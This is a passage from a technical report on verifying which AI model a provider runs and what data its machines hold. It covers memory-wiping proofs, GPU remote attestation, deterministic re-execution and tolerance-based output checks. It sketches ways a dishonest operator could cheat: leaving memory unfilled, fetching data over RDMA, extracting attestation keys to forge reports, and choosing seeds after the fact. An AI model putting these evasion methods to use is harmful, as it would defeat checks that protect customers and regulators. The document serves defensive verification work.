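To regenerate a piece, the prover must first regenerate the earlier pieces it depends on. Some pieces take only a few hashes to regenerate, so the machine uses those as intermediate steps and stores only those that take many. Let q be the number of hashes a prover can compute before the deadline, and γ the smallest number it needs to regenerate a stored piece. A prover that tries to regenerate the noise on demand will miss the deadline if q < γ.

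Amodo's test processor computes 40.9 million hashes a second. With a 1 ms deadline, q is 40,900, and Amodo chose a γ of 65,536.

Most of the hashes in this scheme produce intermediate pieces that the machine later discards. Filling 130 GiB with one large network of pieces would take about 61 hours and about 2,000 times as many hashes as the machine finally stores. Dividing the memory into many small networks is much faster. From tests on smaller amounts of memory, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one compute tray of an NVIDIA GB200 system, without its disks. With the disks, a wipe could take more than 24 hours. Cankaya, who cites Amodo's experiments, likewise expects tens of minutes for all the volatile memory in a group of connected servers, and hours for SSDs. The servers can't do their normal work during a wipe, so wiping is practical only as an occasional check.

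Amodo has demonstrated the basic method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. It overwrote all of an attached SSD and more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory. The operating system and the erasing program needed the rest of the memory. On large servers, samdorey expects less than 1 GiB to remain unerased. That is far too little for a 140 GB model, but it could hold a model with 500 million parameters at two bytes each, or an adapter for a larger model.

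A dishonest prover might also leave part of the memory unfilled and hope that the verifier doesn't query it. By the sampling formula given earlier, 300 random queries to a server with 1 TB of memory would have about a 95% chance of detecting 10 GB left unfilled, so a verifier looking for smaller hidden files would need more queries.

All the connected machines have to hold the noise at the same time, because if the verifier wiped them one after another, the prover could move its hidden data to a machine that was not being tested. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey lists erasing it as an open problem.

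### Telling one server's memory from another's

In a data centre, the data could also be in the memory of a nearby server. Many servers can read one another's memory over the network with very little delay, using remote direct memory access (RDMA). According to figures Cankaya has collected, a server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds (ns), while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds (µs), or 1,000 to 2,000 ns.

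The delay over a well-tuned connection between the server and the verifier's timing device varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. Cankaya estimates that a remote read adds about ten times that much delay, so a suitable deadline should exist. But the figures come from separate measurements of individual components. When the working paper was written, Cankaya knew of no demonstration in which a timed challenge over any level of a data-centre network had distinguished one server's memory from another's. The estimate also assumes that the timing device sits at the server's network connection and that the software bypasses the operating system's usual handling of network traffic.

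Existing timed checks are far too coarse for this. The standard deviation of SAGE's run times, 0.9 ms, is hundreds of times the delay of a remote read. An identical GPU in a nearby server could therefore respond without the verifier noticing, and a GPU 1% faster would finish about 5 ms early. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of rounds until the margin is smaller than the network delay, but within a data centre this would require much more precise timing than they achieved.

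Amodo's 1 ms deadline has a similar problem. In samdorey's description, the deadline should be too short for the prover either to recompute the noise or to fetch it from another device. The 1 ms figure is a deliberate overestimate of the time a message takes to travel to the machine and back. This makes the calculation about recomputing more cautious, but it also gives the prover more time to fetch the noise. If each remote read takes 2 µs, a prover could complete 500 of them, one after another, before the deadline.

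Cankaya suggests thinking in terms of response-time domains, which are sets of places whose response times are too similar for the verifier to tell apart. A timed challenge can show only that the data is somewhere in a given domain. If the domain includes several servers, the verifier can physically disconnect the one it wants to test, or have all of them filled with noise at once.

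## Measurements signed by trusted hardware

The checks described so far work only if the verifier has had a copy of the data or can ask to see parts of it. A customer of a company that keeps its weights secret meets neither condition. The customer may know a published hash, H(W), but can't compute H(n || W) from it.

Remote attestation gets round this with a signature. A protected part of the prover's machine hashes the weights and signs the hash together with the verifier's nonce n:

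σ = Sign(H(W), n).

The operator knows H(W) and n but can't read the signing key, which the hardware protects. If the hardware signs only hashes it has computed itself, a valid σ shows that the weights were on the machine when it hashed them. To check σ, the verifier needs the matching public key, its own nonce and the 32 bytes of H(W).

### From boot measurement to appraisal

Engineers call such a hash a measurement, whether it covers weights, software or settings. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues call the machine under test the attester and its signed measurements evidence. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by deciding whether to send the machine confidential documents. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the attester measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One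 organisation can have several roles. For example, a customer that checks the evidence itself is both verifier and relying party.

A typical check has seven steps.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer puts a signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and then runs it.
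3. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system, the kernel, before running it. The kernel can do the same for the program that loads the model.
4. The verifier sends a nonce.
5. The attester signs the measurements together with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with its reference values. This is the appraisal.
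7. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do.

Each program measures the next one before running it, because a malicious kernel could lie about itself. The machine also has to keep the measurements where later software can't change them. Security chips called Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) have registers for this, as does Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment that protects a whole virtual machine. Software can add a measurement m to such a register but can't choose the register's value. The hardware replaces the old value R with H(R || m), so after three measurements, starting from zero, the register contains

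H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃).

A malicious kernel can add more measurements, but it can't remove its own. The verifier computes the same expression from the three measurements it expects and compares the results.

The read-only code in step 2 is a weak point, because nothing measures it. Birkholz and colleagues call a component like this a root of trust, and the verifier has to trust the endorser's assurance about it. They also note that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself. If the component that supplies them sends false values, the TPM will record them.

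### What an NVIDIA GPU signs

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode in which they can sign evidence about themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Collecting and Verifying Evidence*, the evidence consists of a report with the measurements, a chain of certificates, and details of the GPU's design and software versions. The verifier sends a nonce with its request. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU puts the nonce in the report and signs the report with a private attestation key.

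*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed independent description of this process, based on the H100. The H100's report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives the attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key.

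The chain consists of five certificates. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and an NVIDIA authority signs the certificate for the device identity key. The chain continues up through certificates for that authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root, which signs its own. The GPU supplies two of the certificates. The driver, the software through which the computer controls the GPU, supplies the other three. An attacker who altered the driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own stored copy of NVIDIA's.

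The verifier can be a program on the customer's machine or NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what it checks:

- The nonce in the report matches the one given to the GPU.
- The report's signature is valid.
- The certificates lead to NVIDIA, and none has expired or been revoked.
- The measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.

The result also states whether the GPU's debugging functions are on, since these could let an operator interfere with a running program.

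NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report and fetches the corresponding manifests, so an outdated version with a known flaw will still match its own manifest. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a revocation service that can withdraw trust in a manifest, but a cautious verifier would also set its own minimum versions. The relying party can write such rules in a policy file for NVIDIA's command-line tool.

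The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reports altering the NVIDIA driver and still passing the check. A reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. The driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU has to measure it.

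A complete check therefore combines two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a machine with an Intel processor, where TDX measures the virtual machine and signs the result, the GPU signs its own report, and a remote verifier checks both. If the model runs on several GPUs, the verifier needs a report from each. For its Hopper generation, NVIDIA provides a tool that also checks the switches between the GPUs and how everything is connected.

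Even two valid reports may not show which model is running, because the GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, and the CPU's report covers the virtual machine as it starts, usually before the software has loaded any weights. For a report to cover the model, a program inside the virtual machine has to hash it, and the verifier has to know that this program reports the correct hash.

### Recomputing the expected digest

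The verifier may have to recompute the digest, or hash, that it expects in the report, but it doesn't recompute the signature. How it recomputes the digest depends on what the machine measured.

If the weights are public, the verifier can download them, hash them once and keep only the digest. Both sides must encode the weights the same way before hashing. If the weights are secret, someone who has inspected them, such as a regulator, has to supply the digest.

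The verifier has little choice but to accept the signed manifests for NVIDIA's firmware. Most of the code is closed-source, according to Gu and colleagues, so outsiders can't rebuild it and compare the hashes.

The operator can publish the source code of the software in the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires someone to register the SHA-256 digest of the machine's disk image as a reference value before the production keys are released. But if the operator both built the image and supplied the digest, a match shows only that the machine is running the image the operator chose. To learn what that image does, the verifier needs to read the source code, build the image from it and check that its digest matches the registered one.

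This works only with a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same bytes whenever anyone builds the same source with the same tools. Ordinary builds often don't, because a compiler may record the time or the name of the folder it worked in, and a packaging tool may store files in whatever order the disk lists them. Two untampered builds made a minute apart can therefore have completely different hashes, and the verifier can't tell from the hashes alone whether a timestamp or a back door caused the mismatch.

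To prevent this, developers specify exact versions of every compiler and library, set a fixed date and sort the files. This is tedious, but it means customers don't have to trust whoever built the image. A customer who can't rebuild the image can rely on several independent parties who have, since one honest party is enough to expose a false digest.

A reproducible build links the measured image to its source code, but the source may still contain something harmful. The image's settings also matter, and NVIDIA's template gives the example of an image with remote login disabled and no administrator shell. If an image allowed an administrator to log in, the administrator could replace the model even though the image's measurement was correct.

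### Hashing the weights once at startup

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* shows how a system can include the model in its signed statements. The system lets several parties use a language model on private data with a server that none of them trusts. The model runs in a TDX-protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential computing mode.

The weights, θ, include an adapter that the designers trained to keep private details out of the model's answers. The check works as follows.

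1. At startup, a program in the virtual machine computes h = SHA-256(θ) and stores it.
2. The verifier sends a nonce n, and the environment returns the model statement σ_M = Sign(h, n).
3. The verifier checks the signature using Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates, confirms the nonce and compares h with the expected digest.
4. When the model produces an answer y, the environment signs a further statement,

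σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), n),

where π is the system prompt and σ_in is a signed hash of the private inputs.

The last statement includes σ_M, which ties the answer to the startup digest. The program never hashes the weights again while it runs.

Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while a single answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. Hashing the weights for every answer would therefore make each one at least 20 times slower. At two bytes per parameter, the program hashed roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second. A 140 GB model would take about nine minutes at that rate.

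The remaining overhead is small. In the question-answering tests, hashing the inputs and outputs and having the hardware sign each statement added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. The designers reduced this to 0.003–0.005% by creating a signing key in the protected memory. The hardware certifies this key once, and the key is then used to sign everything else. One hardware signature can also serve many parties if it covers the root of a Merkle tree with a leaf for each party's result.

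Because the program reuses the digest, a fresh nonce shows only that the signature is recent. A server that has run for three months can return a new signature on a three-month-old digest, and the verifier relies on the protected environment to have kept the weights unchanged since then.

The verifier can't rely on the stored digest without also checking the program that computed it. An operator could write a program that loads a cheaper model but always reports the published digest of the expensive one. The signature would be valid and the digest would match, but the measurement of the program would differ from its reference value, so the verifier has to compare those too. This makes reproducible builds important even for a verifier that cares only about the weights.

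The adapter complicates the choice of reference value. Ministral-8B, one of the tested models, has public weights, but h also covers the adapter, so hashing only the public files gives a different digest. The verifier needs either the adapter or a digest from someone who has examined it. Separate digests for the base model and the adapter would at least let anyone confirm the base model.

### What the verifier has to trust instead

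With attestation, the verifier no longer has to trust the operator but depends heavily on the manufacturer. In the Trusted Model Environment, the parties explicitly trust any statement signed with the manufacturer's attestation key. NVIDIA designs its GPUs, writes their firmware, issues their certificates and publishes the reference values, which makes it both endorser and reference value provider in the terms of RFC 9334.

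NVIDIA can also be the verifier. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its remote attestation service says that the service runs in an attested enclave, which offers some protection against tampering but again relies on a hardware manufacturer. Choosing another company's verifier may not remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU and GPU together, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and gives no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. A customer can avoid the cloud service by running NVIDIA's verifier locally, but still needs NVIDIA's certificates and manifests.

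A business choosing a cloud provider may reasonably trust NVIDIA, because NVIDIA has little to gain from helping that provider cheat. Two rival states may be less willing to do so, and some proposals for agreements between them avoid relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. SAGE needs no secret key in the GPU, but it requires trust in an Intel enclave.

The keys must remain secret from the factory onwards. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise the process of installing them can forge evidence. A manufacturer that generates keys outside the chip has to protect them during installation. Generating them inside the chip reduces the risk of a leak, but the manufacturer must then make sure that it certifies only public keys that came from its chips.

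Code with correct measurements can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the control data sent with them exposed. An attacker who controls the host could change this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which might partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Because much of the system is undocumented, they worked out its design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, and they couldn't determine whether some of the data paths were secure.

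Physical security is harder still, because the operator under test usually has possession of the machine. Researchers have published physical attacks that extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, and manufacturers do not claim to stop every such attack. The threat model for confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker who can reach the host machine, read its memory and intercept traffic to the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal connections, which they consider difficult on modern GPUs and likely to destroy the chip.

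An attacker might still accept the loss of a few chips, because one extracted device identity key could be enough to forge reports. With that key, the attacker could sign a report containing any measurements and any nonce, without running the model. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft. If the verifier accepts every genuine GPU, the attacker could extract the key from any of them, including one bought second-hand.

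Birkholz and colleagues describe how a verifier can reduce this risk by storing the keys of particular devices and accepting no others. An operator would then have to extract a key from one of the listed GPUs, which inspectors could seal or monitor.

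## Re-executing a model and requiring identical output

A machine can hold the right weights without using them to answer a customer. The Trusted Model Environment ties each answer to the weights with a signed statement, but the customer has to trust the hardware that signs it. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can instead check the answer by re-execution, running the model again on the same input.

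1. The prover logs every request and answer, and gives the verifier a signed hash of each.
2. The verifier picks some of the logged requests at random and asks for their inputs and settings.
3. The verifier runs the claimed model on those inputs.
4. It hashes its own outputs and compares the hashes with the prover's.

The random selection is the challenge, and as in the spot checks on stored weights, it replaces a nonce because the prover has already committed to its answers. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed. If the prover records the seed, the verifier can repeat the choices.

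The hashes match only if two honest runs agree to the last bit. Often they don't.

### Why honest runs differ

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so around 10^8 the format can represent only every eighth whole number. A computer therefore rounds −10^8 + 1 back to −10^8, and the sum of three numbers depends on the order of addition:

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 0

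Most of the time spent running a language model goes to multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU can split a long sum among several cores, have each core add its share and then combine the partial sums. A four-way split groups the numbers differently from a two-way split, so the rounding differs too.

A GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, which can change the result when software uses atomic adds, with which each core adds its share to the total as soon as it is ready. This is a common explanation for varying answers, but in 2025 Horace He and his colleagues argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that running a language model normally involves no atomic adds. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical in every bit.

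They found that the order of addition changes mainly because the number of other requests changes. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and its software picks a GPU program, or kernel, to suit the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software uses a kernel that splits each sum among several cores. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

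To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model always took the most likely token, which removes the deliberate randomness. It still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two presumably had almost equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one ranked first. If a verifier reran this prompt under the same conditions and compared complete answers, an honest provider would fail more than 92% of the time.

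The smaller model Llama-3.1-8B behaves similarly. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 350 answers one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, after which almost no tokens matched.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that batch size changes the output of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on CPUs as well as GPUs. The differences were usually around one part in ten million, but in one 8-bit setup, values changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch, because the software scaled all the inputs together.

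### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses the same kernel configuration every time and never splits the sums. Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, would be too slow on long texts without splitting the sums, so the lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. A text of 1,000 tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

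With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical, but the model ran more slowly. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests, compared with 26 seconds normally.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode on an NVIDIA H100. The mode also slows every request in the batch. When 11 requests ran at once and only one needed a reproducible answer, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

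Better kernels might remove much of this overhead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models.

*LLM-42* keeps the ordinary kernels and corrects the answer afterwards. The server first generates a few dozen tokens. It then runs the model over those tokens again in a pass of fixed shape, for example eight requests with 64 tokens each, filling any gaps with dummy tokens. The fixed shape keeps the order of addition the same. If the pass gives the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next one from the checking pass and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate values with those from the pass, so that rounding differences can't affect later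 tokens.

In the test with 11 requests, this method reached 911 tokens a second. Gond and colleagues also tried eight workloads in which every request needed a reproducible answer. The server had to recompute 11% of the tokens in the worst workload and less than 3% in the other seven. It typically had to recompute more than 6% when requests arrived over time and the batch size varied more.

The prototype pauses all requests during a checking pass and can't reuse stored work for requests that begin with the same text. Its speed was measured only with Llama-3.1-8B, and it was designed for reproducibility, not to catch a dishonest provider. Still, it would suit an outside verifier, who would need to know the shape of the checking pass but not how busy the server had been.

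In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) apply exact re-execution to disputes between a provider and its customers. In their company's service, each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version, the seed and a hash of the software. The provider publishes a signed receipt with hashes of the request and the output. Anyone who doubts an answer can demand that a committee re-execute the request inside trusted execution environments. The provider loses a deposit unless at least two thirds of the committee's members reproduce its output exactly.

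The company ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, for 10,000 runs in total. It hashed the tokens together with the logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens, and all the hashes matched. Fixing the order of addition made answers only 1.8% slower. This slowdown is far smaller than those in the other measurements, but the vendor reported it for its own engine. The tests also varied the batch size by only 20%, while the load on a public service can change much more. Outputs from an A100 never matched those from an H100. Some early mismatches came from faulty memory, and Alves and colleagues now require operators to turn on error correction.

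Batch size is not the only thing that can change between runs. A server may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored values from an earlier request with the same beginning (prefix). It can also compute the same token either along with the rest of a prompt (prefill) or on its own while writing an answer (decode). *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested all four kinds of variation on an NVIDIA H200 and compared the logits bit by bit. Three of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison with Llama3.1-8B, but none did with Gemma3-4B. The table gives the number of exact matches for Gemma3-4B. FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and Triton are alternative implementations of attention.

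| Serving program | Batch size | Prompt chunks | Prefill against decode | Reused prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
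| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Some of the failures arise because parts of Gemma attend only to a limited window of recent text. Whether FA3 uses special code for this depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, so one user's long request can change the rounding in the computation for another user's short request.

Comparing prefill with decode is especially important for re-execution. A verifier already has the complete answer, so it could process the prompt and answer together in one prefill pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again token by token. But if the serving program rounds differently in prefill and decode, an honest provider's logits won't match the verifier's.

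Vosti avoids these differences by choosing its kernels in advance for a given model and machine, and by reusing stored values only when the preceding tokens are identical. Qin and colleagues support this design with machine-checked proofs about the scheduling and the order of operations in the kernels. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in complete sessions. The proofs assume that the compiler and GPU work correctly, and they do not apply if the verifier uses a different GPU or compiler version.

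### Reproducing the original rounding

A verifier without the same GPUs as the prover could still get identical results by emulating the prover's GPUs in software, reproducing each rounding error. The prover could then use its normal, fast kernels.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply matrices. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how these units round, so the researchers worked it out from carefully chosen inputs. In one test, the products to be added were 1, −1 and a very small number, so the correct result was the small number. On Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, the unit returned 2^−24 correctly but returned zero for 2^−25. When the researchers tried 2^−24 + 2^−25, the result was 2^−24, which shows that the unit cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

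Further tests showed that an Ampere Tensor Core adds eight products to the running total, then the next eight. A Tensor Core in the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. These differences explain why no software settings can make an A100's output match an H100's.

The resulting CPU simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It also reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Badash and colleagues left attention and complete models to future work.

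Cankaya took that step with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Besides the Tensor Cores, the emulator has to imitate the GPU's approximate versions of functions such as the exponential. For the exponential, it uses a 4 GB table with the GPU's exact output for every possible 32-bit input. It also needs a catalogue of the kernels that NVIDIA's library uses for matrices of different shapes.

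On a text of 4,000 tokens, the emulator reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that an A100 computed in one attention block. It also matched a complete run of the model on that GPU. On an H100, with a text of only 100 tokens, the emulator got 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication wrong, because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't cover. The emulator also can't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of the largest models are of this type. Cankaya expects no new difficulty in supporting them, since they use the same arithmetic operations.

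Emulation is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could do the arithmetic for 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long. Imitating the GPU's order of addition as well would take at least 30 CPUs. By the sampling formula, checking 3,200 randomly chosen requests gives a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its requests.

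That calculation is too optimistic because the 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64 and aren't independent draws. If the prover falsifies whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent draws, and the chance of detection falls to about 5%. Drawing the requests from 3,200 different batches would avoid this, but the prover would then have to disclose the conditions of many more batches.

### What the prover has to record

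An emulator or a second GPU can reproduce a result only if the verifier knows how the prover computed it. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers, without any special settings for determinism. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit when the conditions were the same. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as small integers, whose kernels used atomic adds. For everything else, the prover has to record five things:

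- **The hardware type.** Different cards of the same model agreed, and so did the H100 and H200. The A100 and A40 did not, although both belong to the Ampere generation, so the record has to name the exact GPU model.
- **The exact weights**, in the number format that the prover ran.
- **The parallel layout**, or how the prover divided the model among its GPUs. Placing different layers on different GPUs made no difference, but splitting individual matrices can change the order of addition. Prefill and decode may use different layouts.
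- **The software versions.** On an A100, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed nothing. Moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed intermediate values by 1–5%.
- **The batch size** each time the model runs, which means one number for every token generated.

The verifier also needs the seed and the other settings for choosing tokens, which Cankaya deliberately leaves out. If a server processes prompts and partly written answers in the same batch, the prover also has to record the length of each one.

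Tests by Qin and colleagues suggest that even this may not be enough. When vLLM reused a stored prefix in its normal mode, only 3 of 14 results for Llama3.1-8B matched those from a fresh start. The stored values came from an earlier request, so the verifier may also need to know the conditions under which the server processed that request. A verifier that can't recreate all these conditions has to use a weaker check that tolerates small differences.

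With batch-invariant kernels, the prover doesn't have to record batch sizes, but the verifier loses a possible sign of hidden work. If a prover with ordinary kernels adds undeclared requests to a batch, the rounding of the declared ones may change. Cankaya wants to use this to detect hidden work and suggests that an agreement could even require kernels that are not batch-invariant. But the rounding doesn't always change. In Cankaya's tests, a request sometimes gave the same result in a batch of four as in a batch of five, and during prefill, batch size made no difference for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

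### Re-executing training

None of these systems re-executes a training run, which is harder to reproduce than a single answer. After each batch of examples, the training software works backwards through the model to calculate how to change the weights. Common kernels for this step use atomic adds, whose order can vary. The order can vary again when the GPUs add up their results. Any difference becomes part of the weights and affects every later step. Developers can avoid atomic adds, though this slows training somewhat, and Cankaya notes that DeepSeek prefers deterministic methods in training because they are more reproducible and stable.

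The closest experiment comes from Thinking Machines Lab. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the model, and the two usually calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The researchers made these probabilities identical to the last bit throughout a run in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve maths problems. But they compared two programs within a single run, whereas a verifier would have to repeat the run and get the same weights.

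Badash and colleagues mention an earlier method that makes training verifiable by rounding intermediate results so that small differences between GPUs can't build up. The developer has to store a record of the rounding decisions, which takes a lot of space. Hawkeye doesn't need such a record, but the Hawkeye paper does not yet apply it to training spread across many machines.

Some rules for advanced AI apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who study cryptographic proofs of training, say regulators have to rely on developers' own reports of that amount because no technical way to verify training exists. Some methods do work on a small scale, but the claim is fair for the largest training runs.

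## Re-executing a model and comparing within a tolerance

A verifier that can't recreate the prover's exact conditions will get slightly different numbers, and comparing hashes won't show whether the difference is small or large. The prover therefore has to send something that lets the verifier measure the difference, such as the answer itself or some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

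The verifier also has to decide how large a distance to accept. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a test between two hypotheses. Under the first, the prover followed an agreed specification of the weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed, and any differences come from rounding. Under the second, the prover deviated from the specification, for instance by quantising the weights. The test has four steps.

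1. The verifier runs the agreed model on trusted hardware to produce a calibration set of honest outputs. If it accepts several types of GPU, it includes outputs from each.
2. It re-executes these outputs and gives each batch a score that grows with the distance between the two runs.
3. It sets a threshold τ that few honest batches exceed, for example 1% of them.
4. It scores the prover's batch in the same way and flags the batch if the score S is greater than τ.

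A higher threshold causes fewer false mismatches but misses more deviations. Researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve, to compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of deviating batches flagged against the share of honest batches flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a random deviating batch scores higher than a random honest one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than random guessing.

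### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), needs only the answer's tokens and the seed. It relies on how serving programs such as vLLM choose tokens. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. The program adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The seed determines the noise, so two machines with the same seed and the same logits always pick the same token.

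The verifier checks an answer as follows.

1. It feeds the prompt and the prover's whole answer through the claimed model in one pass, which gives the logits ℓ at every position.
2. It regenerates the Gumbel noise g from the seed and computes zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ for each token i. T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is.
3. It finds the token with the highest z, which is the one it would have picked itself. Call this token t̂.
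4. It scores the prover's token t* by how far it falls short: δ = z(t̂) − z(t*).
5. It clips very large scores to a maximum, averages the scores over the batch and compares the average with the threshold.

For example, suppose the verifier's totals are 10.2 for token A, 10.1 for B and 4.0 for C. If the prover sent A, the score is 0. If it sent B, the score is 0.1, which a small rounding difference could easily explain. If it sent C, the score is 6.2, which is very hard to explain by rounding. In a batch of 100 tokens where 98 match and two score 0.1, the average is 0.002. Replacing one of those two with token C raises the average to 0.063.

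When Gond and colleagues compared complete answers, almost no tokens matched after the first difference. Token-DiFR avoids this problem because the verifier scores each token given the text the prover wrote before it.

Scores must be clipped to a maximum because some are infinite. Serving programs usually discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, and a token near the cut-off may be kept on one machine and discarded on the other. With Llama 3.1 8B, this happened to about one token in 2,500 even in honest runs. Without a maximum, a single such token would decide the result for the whole batch. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen maximum could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

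The customer or the verifier should choose the seed. A prover that chose it after writing the answer could try many seeds and report the one with the lowest score.

### How many tokens the verifier needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. For the honest runs, they varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the serving program. Then they introduced one deviation at a time. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs on both A100 and H200 GPUs. The cache in the third row holds intermediate values for earlier tokens.

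| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

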